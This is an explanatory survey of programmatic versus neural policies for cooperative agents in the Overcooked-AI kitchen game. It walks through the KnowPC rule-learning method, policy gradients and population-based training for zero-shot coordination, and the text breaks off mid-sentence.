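# Interpretable programs versus neural networks as policies for cooperative agents

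## Cooperative agents and the two ways to write a policy

A cooperative agent is software or a robot that works towards a goal with a person or another machine. Its policy is the rule that takes what it observes at a given moment and returns an action. There are two common ways to write a policy. A neural policy uses a neural network to choose actions, and its behaviour depends on many thousands of numbers adjusted during training. A programmatic policy is code, a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, which its supporters hope is short enough for a person to read. Neural policies dominate research on cooperation, but some researchers argue for programs, chiefly for agents that have to work with partners they have never met.

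### A game with one shared reward

Researchers usually describe the joint task as a game. *KnowPC* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which argues for programs, uses a two-player version with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂, a transition function T, and a reward function R. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. T takes the current state and both agents' actions and gives the next state. R takes the same inputs and gives a single number that both agents receive as their reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

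The game runs for H steps. If the first agent follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂, the quantity they both want to make large is

J(π₁, π₂) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ],  with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜ and bₜ are the actions the two policies choose in that state. E is the average over any randomness in the game and the policies. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, and with γ = 1 the formula gives the expected final score. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, write the objective as J(π), naming only the policy of the agent they control. This shorthand hides the difficulty that the same π can earn a high J with one partner and almost nothing with another.

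### The kitchen

Researchers usually test cooperative agents in a cooking game called Overcooked-AI. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two chefs work in a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, collect the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. In the paper, a game lasts 400 steps, and a score of 200 means the chefs delivered ten soups.

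At every step a chef has six options: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the chef is facing (taking an onion, filling a pot, or putting something down on a counter, for example). In the version that *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes, if both chefs try to step onto the same tile, neither moves. Both players can see the entire kitchen, but neither can see the other's policy.

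Five layouts have become standard, and each requires a different kind of coordination. In Cramped Room, the chefs share a small space and constantly bump into each other, so the problem is mostly avoiding collisions. Asymmetric Advantages puts them in separate areas, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering soup, and a good pair divides the work accordingly. In Coordination Ring, the chefs circle a central obstacle between two corners, which goes well only if they agree on a direction. In Forced Coordination, neither chef can serve a soup alone, so they have to pass ingredients and dishes to each other. In Counter Circuit, the chefs can carry onions the long way round, but it is faster to pass them across the middle counter, which works only if both chefs think of it.

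### Why a stranger is hard to cook with

The simplest way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, where the agent practises with copies of itself and keeps whatever raises the joint score. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show that a partner's mistake can hurt when the game is cooperative. In the competitive game, the agent assumes the human will make the best move against it and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points that depends on the human choosing correctly, and gets 1 when the human doesn't.

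Even two players who make no mistakes can fail to coordinate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Because they can't agree on a lever beforehand, the best they can expect is 0.1 points. Suppose one lever is now worth only 0.9. A pair that trains together will never settle on that lever, and will arbitrarily pick one of the other nine because they are worth more. If two players from different pairs then play together, they can expect about 0.11 points. The right choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one a stranger could single out.

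Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents also learned arbitrary conventions in the cooking game Overcooked. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for a delivery from it while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they relied on everyone circling in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave up and moved. These habits aren't bad in themselves, but they work only with a partner who shares them.

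The usual remedy is population-based training, which in the broad sense means training an agent with a varied set of simulated partners. An early form, which Carroll and colleagues tried, keeps a population of agents that learn by playing with one another and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. It showed much the same failings as self-play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, explain that agents that share a reward and learn together drift towards playing alike. Their own method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents separately so that each develops its own habits. It saves a copy of each agent at beginner, intermediate and expert level, freezes these copies, and trains a new agent to do well with all of them. The new agent and a human proxy delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when the agent had trained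 with the full pool, and 4.7 when it had trained with experts alone.

A human proxy is a model that imitates recorded human play, and researchers use it because real participants are expensive. Carroll and colleagues recorded roughly 16 games between people on each layout and built their proxy from about half of those games. The proxy sometimes got stuck repeating one move, so they added a rule that makes it act at random when that happens. It also cannot learn during a game, whereas a person can work out a partner's quirks and adjust to them. An agent's score with a proxy is therefore weaker evidence of how well it would play with people than it looks.

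Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a partner not met in training, with no practice together. Hu and colleagues defined it more narrowly, for agents whose designers all prepare for strangers but cannot agree on strategies in advance. Most later work uses the wider sense and counts humans among the strangers. An easy test is cross-play, in which researchers train several agents separately by the same method and then pair them up. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *OvercookedV2* with ten self-play agents on each layout. They then repeated the test with agents whose self-play games began from kitchen states that had come up in mixed pairings. Each agent still trained only with itself, so the change could not teach the agents shared habits.

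| Layout | Self-play agent with its own copy | With a stranger | With a stranger, after training from more varied states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

On two of the five Overcooked layouts, agents scored almost as well with strangers as with themselves. On the other three, much of the gap closed once the agents had seen more of the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate on an unusual counter, and that the game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used tests. Gessler and colleagues' conclusion seems right for Forced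 Coordination but less complete for the two layouts where the chefs circulate, because agents there still scored 71 and 44 points less with strangers than with themselves.

The distinction matters for programs because the two faults need different fixes. An agent that freezes when a plate is out of place needs rules that cover more situations, and those rules can work without anyone reading them. If two chefs disagree about which way round to walk, it might help if one could find out what the other is going to do.

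Training with a wider range of partners does not guarantee teamwork either. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) designed a kitchen where sharing ingredients earns more points than working alone. A hand-written strategy that shares ingredients scored 408, and one that works alone scored 306. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored about the same as the strategy that works alone. Paleja and colleagues suspect that practice with many unskilled partners teaches an agent to do everything itself.

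### One decision, written twice

Suppose a chef's hands are empty and a pot of soup is ready. The example below shows a rule for that moment beside the sort of output a network gives. The rule is an English version of one from a program that Gu and colleagues' method found for Counter Circuit. The probabilities are made up to show the form.

| Programmatic policy | Neural policy |
|---|---|
| If a dish dispenser is within reach, and a pot holds finished soup, and my hands are empty, then go to the dish dispenser and take a dish. | up 0.03, down 0.02, left 0.88, right 0.02, stay 0.01, interact 0.04 |

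Someone who reads the rule can see which facts matter and which, such as the partner's position, don't. The rule applies to every kitchen state that meets its three conditions, including states that never came up in training, and it specifies the errand.

The network's output shows its likely next move in this exact state and how strongly it favours that move, but not why. It may go left because the dishes are there, or because it has picked up a habit of going left around the counter. To find out what it would do if the pot were one tile further along, one has to change the input and run the network again. One can inspect the weights, but the three image-processing layers of the network that Carroll and colleagues used contain 23,750 of them (calculated from the layer sizes), and no single weight stands for anything like "soup is ready".

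The rule also leaves out information. "Go to the dish dispenser" is a macro-action, a high-level action that a fixed routine turns into single moves. In Gu and colleagues' system, a path-finding routine chooses those moves, so the rule gives the destination but not the route. In Coordination Ring, the route is what a partner needs to know, so the network's "left 0.88" is more informative than the rule.

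A reader also can't interpret each rule separately. The program has eight rules, followed by a random move for situations that none of them covers. Its sixth rule also applies when the chef's hands are empty and soup is ready, and sends the chef to fetch a dish that someone has left on a counter. If the computer works down the list and follows the first rule that fits, an earlier rule will always apply before the sixth when a dish dispenser is within reach. The sixth rule looks sensible on its own, so a reader could easily expect the chef to follow it even then.

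### What "interpretable" can mean

That example separates meanings that the word "interpretable" tends to combine. In the weakest sense, a policy is interpretable if a person can read its text. Each condition and action means something in plain words, such as "holding an onion". Any program written in a sensibly chosen vocabulary is interpretable in this sense, however long it is.

Simulatability is a stricter standard. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes it as a person's ability to work through every calculation a model makes, from input to output, in reasonable time. He concludes that rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also notes that a large tree can be quick to use even when nobody could keep all of it in mind, since each decision follows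 a single path from top to bottom. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies this standard to decision trees, by capping their depth. A kitchen policy with eight rules would probably meet it, but one with eighty might not.

The third sense is prediction during play. A partner has to anticipate the agent's next move within seconds while controlling their own chef, often without the policy in front of them. This sense matters most for teamwork, and it can occur without the other two. People in Carroll and colleagues' study had no policy to read, but they learned that the self-play agents always left the pot in Cramped Room by the same path, and kept out of the way. In the experiments of *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, arrows on the screen showed people where the agent was likely to go next, which gave them a prediction without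 a readable policy. Conversely, a person could easily study a program beforehand, understand every line and still be too slow to use that knowledge during play.

Researchers don't always say which sense of "interpretable" they mean, but Paleja and colleagues are more careful than most. They call their decision trees interpretable because the trees give users some awareness of the agent's behaviour, "possibly" let them simulate its decisions, and let them edit it. Their trees also show that a readable policy can be probabilistic, since each branch ends in a set of probabilities over macro-actions.

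### The claim and its price

Gu and colleagues argue that a program's logic is stable, so it keeps making the same decision for the same reasons when the partner or the kitchen changes. A human partner can also understand it, which they expect to increase trust and make cooperation more efficient. They argue that a neural network mostly fits correlations between actions and expected rewards, which makes it opaque to partners and fragile in new settings. However, programs are hard to optimise. Training improves a network by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to its numbers, each in the direction that raises the score. A program is made of discrete pieces and is non-differentiable, meaning that there is no such direction to follow, so an algorithm has to find a good program some other way. Paleja and colleagues found the same trade-off in their study, where the neural agents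 were easier to train and scored better with people.

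## The case for programs

Before August 2024, researchers had already trained programs to drive cars and control traffic lights, but work on zero-shot coordination kept the neural network and varied the partners it practised with. Gu and colleagues proposed replacing the network with a learned program, which was new to zero-shot coordination. Their method, KnowPC, learns a short list of if-then rules for playing Overcooked.

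Advocates of programs argue that partners will cooperate better with an agent they understand, and that exact rules won't break when details change. To support the first claim, they cite an evaluation by Siu and colleagues of learned and rule-based agents as human teammates in the card game Hanabi. For the second, they suggest that a concise program is less able than a large network to fit the quirks of one kitchen or one partner.

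Gu and colleagues test agents' robustness with unfamiliar partners. Their harder test, ZSC+, also puts the agents in unfamiliar kitchens. Kitchens differ between households, so an agent that can cook in only one isn't much use.

### Thirteen conditions and nine actions

A KnowPC program is a list of rules in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one task. Gu and colleagues designed the language themselves, and its grammar fits on two lines:

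program = [rule₁, rule₂, …]
rule = if B₁ and B₂ and … then A

Each B is one of 13 conditions or the negation of one, and A is one of nine macro-actions. Four conditions describe what the chef is holding: nothing, an onion, a dish or soup. The other nine describe whether the chef can reach the serving hatch, the onion dispenser, the dish dispenser, an empty counter, a counter with an onion on it, one with a dish, one with soup, an "idle" pot waiting for onions, or a "ready" pot of finished soup.

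Each of the nine macro-actions matches one of those nine kinds of place. It sends the chef to the nearest place of that kind and makes the chef interact with it. The language needs no separate macro-actions for taking, dropping and filling, since the effect depends on what the chef is carrying. A program can have any number of rules, and a rule can have any number of conditions. A rule cannot contain another rule, but adding the outer rule's conditions to the inner one has the same effect.

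The vocabulary has no condition for how many onions are in a pot, how far away a place is, or what happened a moment ago, and no macro-action for standing still. Gu and colleagues deliberately left out conditions about the other chef, reasoning that its behaviour shows up in the state of the pots and counters.

### Working out who caused what

KnowPC first learns how the kitchen works. Two copies of the current program play together, each making a random move 30% of the time, and the system records what changes at every step. One record might show that the chef's hands went from empty to holding an onion while the soup in a pot cooked for one more time step. A component called the extractor has to work out which of these changes the chef caused.

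It does this by counting. For each kind of transition (a set of changes that happen together), the extractor tallies the moves the chef was making when the transition occurred. It then calculates the entropy of that tally:

H(p) = − Σₐ P(a) · log P(a)

Here P(a) is the share of occurrences in which the chef made move a. Entropy is low when one move accounts for nearly all the occurrences and high when the moves are spread evenly. An onion appears in a chef's empty hands only when the chef interacts with something, so P(interact) is 1 and the entropy is 0. A pot keeps cooking whatever the chef does. If all six moves are equally common while it cooks, the entropy is log 6, or about 1.79 with natural logarithms.

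The extractor attributes a transition to the chef only if the entropy is at most 0.1. With natural logarithms, this means a single move has to account for about 98% of the occurrences.

Entropy alone does not rule out coincidences. Suppose the chef picks up an onion at the moment its teammate puts a dish on a counter. The combined transition always occurs with "interact", so its entropy is 0 even though the chef had nothing to do with the dish. The extractor therefore compares transitions in pairs and discards any that contains a shorter one. Here it keeps "hands go from empty to onion" and discards the version with the dish.

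The extractor finds the changes that the teammate caused by checking the same step from the teammate's side for transitions it has already attributed to the chef. This works because both chefs have the same abilities. Gu and colleagues note that partners with different abilities would need separate treatment, which would matter for a robot working with a person. The extractor classes any remaining changes, such as soup cooking, as happening by themselves.

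### From causes to preconditions

The next component, the reasoner, links these transitions in a graph. In symbols, a transition has the form

Iⱼ ∧ Iₖ →ᵃ I′ⱼ ∧ I′ₖ

which means that if facts Iⱼ and Iₖ both hold and the chef makes move a, facts I′ⱼ and I′ₖ will hold afterwards. For example, if the chef's hands are empty and the chef is facing the onion dispenser, "interact" leaves the chef holding an onion. The reasoner goes through the graph twice to find the preconditions of each macro-action, meaning the conditions that have to hold before the action is worth taking.

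The first pass collects the conditions the interaction needs to work. The onion dispenser gives nothing to a chef whose hands are full, so "go to the onion dispenser" gets the precondition "hands empty". Gu and colleagues call this single-step reasoning.

The next pass of multi-step reasoning adds preconditions based on what the interaction produces and what the chef needs in order to use it. An onion is useful if there is an idle pot to put it in, so "go to the onion dispenser" also gets the precondition "an idle pot exists". The reasoner skips any condition that contradicts an existing one. For instance, collecting soup requires a dish and leaves an empty pot, and filling an empty pot requires an onion. A chef can't hold a dish and an onion at once, so "holding an onion" doesn't become a precondition of going to collect soup.

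Although it is called "multi-step", the published algorithm looks only one result ahead. It also assumes a ready-made translation between the recorded facts and the terms of the DSL. For example, a pot with two onions in it has to count as "idle". KnowPC therefore learns the rules of the kitchen itself, but expresses them in a vocabulary that people chose.

### Searching for a program

To show why the preconditions matter, Gu and colleagues count the possible programs of a moderate size. They take a program with eight rules that draws on eight of the macro-actions and 12 of the conditions, with up to four conditions in each rule. There are 12 ways to choose one condition, 66 ways to choose two, 220 to choose three and 495 to choose four. Each chosen condition can be plain or negated, so the number of possible "if" parts is

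12 · 2 + 66 · 4 + 220 · 8 + 495 · 16 = 9,968.

Multiplying by eight actions gives 79,744 possible rules. Eight rules in a row give 79,744⁸, or about 1.64 × 10³⁹ programs.

That figure includes many useless programs, such as those with a rule that applies only to a chef holding an onion and a dish at once. It also counts programs separately when they behave identically. If the reasoner fixes two conditions for every action, a rule can add at most two of the other ten. This leaves 201 possible "if" parts per action, and the total falls to about 4.5 × 10²⁵. That is still far too many programs to try, so the preconditions probably help mainly by improving the programs that remain. When every rule makes some sense, even a random program has a reasonable chance of delivering a soup.

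KnowPC searches for programs with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best ones so far. It starts with 200 random programs, then repeatedly picks pairs and swaps parts of their rule lists. It keeps a population of ten, favouring the programs that score highest when they play with a copy of themselves, and runs for 50 rounds. Genetic algorithms usually make small random changes called mutations too, but Gu and colleagues left these out because a mutation could break a precondition. The programs are rewarded only for delivering soup, whereas earlier work on neural agents often added rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, to speed up learning.

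The program with the best self-play score could still be a poor partner for a stranger, so Gu and colleagues test the programs with a range of partners and choose the program with the highest total score. The partners, which range from the highest-scoring program to the simplest, form a Pareto set. This set contains every program that no other program beats on both training score and simplicity (measured by the number of conditions). The idea comes from population-based training, but these partners all use the same vocabulary and come from the same search, so they probably differ from one another much less than human strangers do.

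### Reading a program by hand

Gu and colleagues print one complete program, which KnowPC found for Counter Circuit. In English, its rules are as follows.

| Rule | The chef is holding | Within the chef's reach | The chef goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an onion | an idle pot | the idle pot |
| 2 | nothing | the dish dispenser and a ready soup | the dish dispenser |
| 3 | a dish | a ready soup | the ready soup |
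| 4 | nothing | the onion dispenser and an idle pot, but no ready soup | the onion dispenser |
| 5 | a dish | an empty counter | the empty counter, to put the dish down |
| 6 | nothing | a ready soup and a dish on a counter | the dish on the counter |
| 7 | nothing | an idle pot and an onion on a counter | the onion on the counter |
| 8 | soup | the serving hatch | the serving hatch |
| Otherwise | | | a random action |

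The original program is a series of separate "if" statements, so a reader has to know how the computer runs them. Gu and colleagues base the structure on rule lists, where the first rule that fits decides the action. The program only makes sense when read this way. A chef who is holding a dish while soup is ready satisfies rule 3 (collect the soup) and, if there is an empty counter, rule 5 (put the dish down). If rule 5 took priority, the chef would keep putting dishes down instead of using them, and the pair would rarely deliver anything.

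Suppose two chefs both follow this program. Their hands are empty, one soup is ready and both can reach the dish dispenser.

1. Rule 2 sends both chefs to the dish dispenser.
2. The chef who arrives first takes a dish and heads for the soup under rule 3. The soup is still in the pot, so rule 2 still applies to the other chef, who takes a dish as well.
3. The chef in front collects the soup and takes it to the hatch under rule 8. The pot is now empty.
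4. The other chef is left holding a dish with no soup to put in it. Rule 5 sends this chef to put the dish on a counter, and rule 4 then sends it to fetch an onion.

The abandoned dish will probably stay where it is. When the next soup is ready, rule 2 takes priority over rule 6, so the chefs will fetch a new dish from the dispenser for as long as they can reach it. The wasted trip can happen with every soup, and each trip can use up another counter. If the counters fill up, rule 5 will stop working too, and a chef with a spare dish will act at random.

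A chef holding an onion can also get stuck. The only rule for this chef is Rule 1, which requires an idle pot. If every pot is cooking or full of finished soup, no rule applies, and the chef acts at random at each step. It can't serve the finished soup because it would have to put the onion down first, and no rule does that. It has to wait for its partner to empty a pot or for a random action to get rid of the onion. A chef with empty hands also acts at random while every pot is cooking. To a human partner, the chef would seem to be wandering about for no reason.

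The order of the rules also affects teamwork. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the middle counter saves a long walk, but no rule in this program puts an onion on a counter. The chef also won't pick up an onion from a counter while it can reach both dispensers, because rule 2 or rule 4 always applies before rule 7. If a person starts passing onions to this chef, it will ignore the onions and walk to the dispenser.

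The wasted trip for a dish happens because the DSL has no conditions that refer to the teammate. A program can tell what a partner has done from the pots and counters, as Gu and colleagues say, but only afterwards. By the time one chef has emptied the pot, the other has already fetched a dish. A condition such as "my partner is holding a dish" would prevent this.

In Zhang and colleagues' work, a language model writes a policy tree that first predicts what the partner will do. If the tree predicts that the partner will deliver a finished soup, it can start on the onions for the next one. In Counter Circuit, the tree averaged 118 and 116 points from the two starting positions with AI partners, while a version without the prediction averaged 106 and 105. The gain is modest, given standard deviations of 15 to 21 points within each condition, but it is in the expected direction.

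A person can find all of these faults by reading the rules, which is an advantage of programs. With a neural policy, one would have to run many games and happen to see the situations that reveal the faults. But almost every fault here depends on how the rules interact, which is easy to miss. Gu and colleagues, for example, call rule 6 reasonable without mentioning that rule 2 usually overrides it.

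### How well the programs play

Gu and colleagues compared KnowPC with six neural methods. Three are self-play, an early form of population-based training, and Fictitious Co-Play. MEP (Maximum-Entropy Population-Based Training) rewards variety in the pool of practice partners. COLE (Cooperative Open-ended Learning) focuses training on the partners in its pool that the agent cooperates with badly. E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training) trains an agent with a partner that mixes moves from the agent's own policy with random ones, and also teaches the agent to predict a teammate's next move.

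KnowPC had the highest average score when all seven methods were paired with one another on the five standard layouts. That average includes each method's games with itself, which tend to go better than games with strangers, so it doesn't purely measure zero-shot coordination. With those games excluded, every neural method scored higher with KnowPC than with any other partner. This is good evidence that the programs are easy for other agents to work with, at least in this game.

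The results with human proxies were more mixed. Each agent played ten games per layout, and the agent and the proxy took turns controlling each chef. KnowPC scored much higher than the neural methods in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, but slightly lower than the best of them in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. Gu and colleagues suggest that the last two layouts may require the agent to attend more closely to its teammate, and they propose adding a model of the teammate in future work.

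This explanation fits the DSL well. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, the chefs work in separate areas and can't block each other, so an agent loses little by ignoring its partner's position. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the chefs share narrow spaces, and a policy with no condition about the other chef cannot choose errands that avoid the other chef.

For the ZSC+ test, Gu and colleagues made two new sets of five layouts by moving some of the dispensers, pots and other fixtures. They then tested the policies trained in the original kitchens on these layouts, without further training. All the neural methods got worse, and KnowPC did much better than any of them on both sets. Gu and colleagues conclude that the networks had failed to learn the logic behind their decisions. That may be right, but KnowPC also has a built-in routine that finds the way to a pot wherever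 it is, which could explain some of the difference.

KnowPC was also the fastest method to train.

| Method | Training time for one layout (hours) |
|---|---|
| KnowPC | 0.1 |
| Self-play | 0.5 |
| E3T | 1.9 |
| Population-based training | 2.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.6 |
| MEP | 17.9 |
| COLE | 36 |

Gu and colleagues measured only their own time and took the others from the original papers, so the methods probably ran on different hardware. That is unlikely to explain why COLE took 360 times as long, but it could explain much of the gap between KnowPC and plain self-play. The times also leave out the work of designing the DSL, which someone would have to repeat for a different task.

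### What the search owes to the reasoner

Gu and colleagues then removed parts of KnowPC to see which ones mattered. One version kept only single-step reasoning. Another had no reasoner and relied on the genetic algorithm alone to find good rules. The table shows each version's average score over five runs of the whole method, with each program playing with a copy of itself.

| Layout | Full KnowPC | Single-step reasoning only | No reasoner |
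|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 445.6 | 346.0 | 0 |
| Cramped Room | 194.8 | 144.0 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 152.8 | 132.0 | 0 |
| Forced Coordination | 223.6 | 61.2 | 0 |
| Counter Circuit | 158.4 | 116.8 | 0 |

Without the reasoner, the search never found a program that delivered any soup, probably because the reward gives no credit for partial progress. A delivery needs working rules for fetching onions, filling the pot, fetching a dish, collecting the soup and serving it, and a program with four of these scores the same as a program with none. If every program in the population scores 0, the genetic algorithm has no basis for choosing among them. The preconditions solve this by making each rule sensible before the search begins.

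The single-step version's score fell the most in Forced Coordination, by 73%. Full KnowPC's results also varied the most between runs in this layout, with a reported variance of about 112, compared with about 5 in Asymmetric Advantages. A single run there might turn out badly, but training takes only six minutes, so one could run the method several times and keep the best program.

The ablation strengthens the case for KnowPC but weakens any general case for programs. A readable language and a standard search were not enough, even in a small kitchen with a vocabulary made for it. KnowPC also had to work out sensible rules in advance, and its method for doing this depends on a world with few kinds of objects, clear causes and a person who has already named the relevant conditions and actions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this last step needs some expert knowledge, and suggest that large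 language models might supply the definitions.

### Claims that remain untested

Gu and colleagues did not test their claim about trust. No person played with a KnowPC agent or had to read a program and predict what it would do. The partners in the experiments were neural networks, other programs and models of human play, none of which could read the rules. Any advantage in the scores therefore came from how the programs play, not from partners understanding them. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they can understand such a program and whether understanding it helps them play better.

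All the experiments also took place in Overcooked. If Gessler and colleagues are right that most failures with strangers in this game come from unfamiliar situations, KnowPC's strong results may be mostly due to its rules covering more situations. That would be a benefit, but the results would then be weaker evidence that programs help two strangers settle on the same convention.

Other researchers do not seem to have repeated the experiments. In January 2026, first author Yin Gu's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed KnowPC only as a preprint. The later work on programmatic policies listed there is about traffic signals and congestion control in computer networks. Zhang and colleagues tested their policy tree on the same five layouts in 2026 but neither cited KnowPC nor compared the tree with it.

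In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) don't cite it either, although they also want cooperative agents to use readable code. Their reason is different: another agent can read source code and respond to it, which it can't easily do with millions of network weights. In both of these later projects, a language model writes the program. Gu and colleagues had suggested using language models to define the vocabulary, but Zhang and colleagues still define the actions by hand.

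## The case for neural networks

The main argument for keeping neural networks is that they can learn by gradient descent from random starting weights, without needing sensible conditions for each action to be worked out first. KnowPC's search never found a program that delivered soup until another component had worked out such conditions.

### How a network improves

Let θ stand for all the network's weights, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the network chooses move a in state s. Each game leaves a record τ of every state and move, and earns a total reward R(τ). With a partner whose policy stays fixed, the expected score is

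J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) · R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible games and P_θ(τ) is the probability of each one. The gradient ∇J is a list of slopes, one for each weight, which show how quickly the expected score rises as that weight increases. Since ∇log P = ∇P / P, the gradient is also an average over games:

∇J(θ) = E [ R(τ) · ∇log P_θ(τ) ].

To get the probability of a game, one multiplies the probabilities of the starting state, the agent's moves, the partner's moves and the kitchen's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the agent's moves depend on θ, so the other terms vanish:

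∇J(θ) = E [ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

This formula is the policy gradient. An algorithm can estimate it by playing games, without knowing the kitchen's rules or the partner's policy. It then changes the weights so that moves from high-scoring games become more likely. Many versions replace R(τ) with the "advantage" of each move, which Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, write as Q − V. V is the expected score before the agent chooses a move, and Q is the expected score after. A move then becomes more likely only if it is better than the agent's average.

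The formula works only if log π_θ has a slope with respect to every weight. A neural network meets this condition because its calculations are smooth almost everywhere and its last step gives every move a nonzero probability. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, even if there are millions.

Gradient training still needs some reward to learn from. If no game produces a soup, R is always 0 and so is the estimated gradient. To avoid this, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, also rewarded intermediate steps in making soup for the first 5 million of 15 million training steps. A network trained on the same rewards as KnowPC without its reasoner might therefore have failed too.

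### A program with one rule

In the program "if x is above c, do A, else do B", x is a number the agent observes and c is a threshold it has to learn. The program chooses its move with probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. A small change in c leaves this logarithm at 0 unless c crosses x, so its slope with respect to c is 0. If c exactly equals x, the probability of A jumps between 0 and 1 and there is no slope. The policy gradient formula therefore gives 0, and training would leave c at its starting value, however badly the program played.

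Making the program's choices random doesn't let gradient training adjust its thresholds. Suppose the program takes action A with probability 0.9 when x is above c and 0.1 when x is below. The log-probability is still flat on both sides of c, so gradient training could adjust the 0.9 and the 0.1, but not c.

Choosing which condition to test is harder still, because the log-probability has no gradient with respect to that choice. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and no small change leads from "holding an onion" to "a pot is ready".

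However, the expected score may still vary smoothly with c. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, A earns x points, and B always earns 0.6. The best threshold is clearly 0.6. The expected score and its slope are

J(c) = 0.6c + (1 − c²)/2  and  dJ/dc = 0.6 − c.

At c = 0.3 the slope is 0.3, so raising the threshold would help, but the policy gradient formula gives 0. The formula is wrong here because its derivation assumes that each move's probability changes smoothly. The improvement comes entirely from cases where x is right at the threshold and the decision flips, which the formula leaves out.

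An algorithm can still search a non-differentiable program by trying different thresholds and estimating the slope from the scores. The expected score is about 0.619 at c = 0.25 and 0.649 at c = 0.35, a rise of 0.03 over a distance of 0.1, which gives the correct slope of 0.3. But this method needs separate games for each threshold, whereas a network gets the slopes for all its weights from the same games. This method also works less well when x can take only a few values, as is common in a grid kitchen, because the score then stays flat between sudden jumps.

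### Training with many partners

Gradient training is useful for cooperation because the same method works with any number of partners. The algorithm picks a random partner for each game and updates the weights as usual, so the agent learns to raise its average score across all of them. In Fictitious Co-Play, the partners are frozen copies that Strouse and colleagues saved from their 32 self-play agents. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners with no extra training. The new agent has to adapt to these partners because they are frozen, and its memory lets it respond to what a partner did earlier in the game.

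The less skilled copies mattered even more with a weak partner than with the human proxy. When the partner was an untrained network, agents that had practised with the full pool delivered an average of 8.6 soups, compared with 1.0 for those that had practised only with experts. Adding partners with different network designs to the full pool did not improve results further.

Strouse and colleagues also tested their agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred it to all the other agents, including one trained with a model of human play. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

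The main weakness of this method is that all the practice partners try to earn the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup in a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves. Self-play produces partners that only make onion soup, so an agent trained with them ruins the person's plan. More random starts would not fix this, because the reward would still lead every partner to make onion soup.

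Later methods tried to make the partners more varied. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), or MEP, rewards the practice partners for increasing the entropy of their average policy. If one chef always goes left and another always goes right, their average is an even split, which has high entropy. But two chefs who each choose at random have the same average, so high entropy doesn't guarantee that the partners have different policies.

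In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the partners in such pools differ, on a scale where 0 means that two agents behave identically. In the Forced Coordination layout, the most similar pair scored 0.005 in the MEP pool and 0.112 in the Fictitious Co-Play pool. In this layout, at least, the MEP pool contained two almost identical partners even though its training rewarded variety.

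E3T, from 2023, replaced the pool with a single, partly random partner, which saves the cost of training a population first.

### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Researchers have since tried alternatives to training with a fixed pool of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) replaces the pool with GAMMA, a generative model that can produce new partners. The model can learn from simulated agents, and a small amount of human data can then make its partners more like people. In 2025, Jha and colleagues introduced CEC, which trains a single self-play agent on many kitchen layouts instead of varying its partners.

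Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety by making some states costly for the practice partners. A partner's reward becomes

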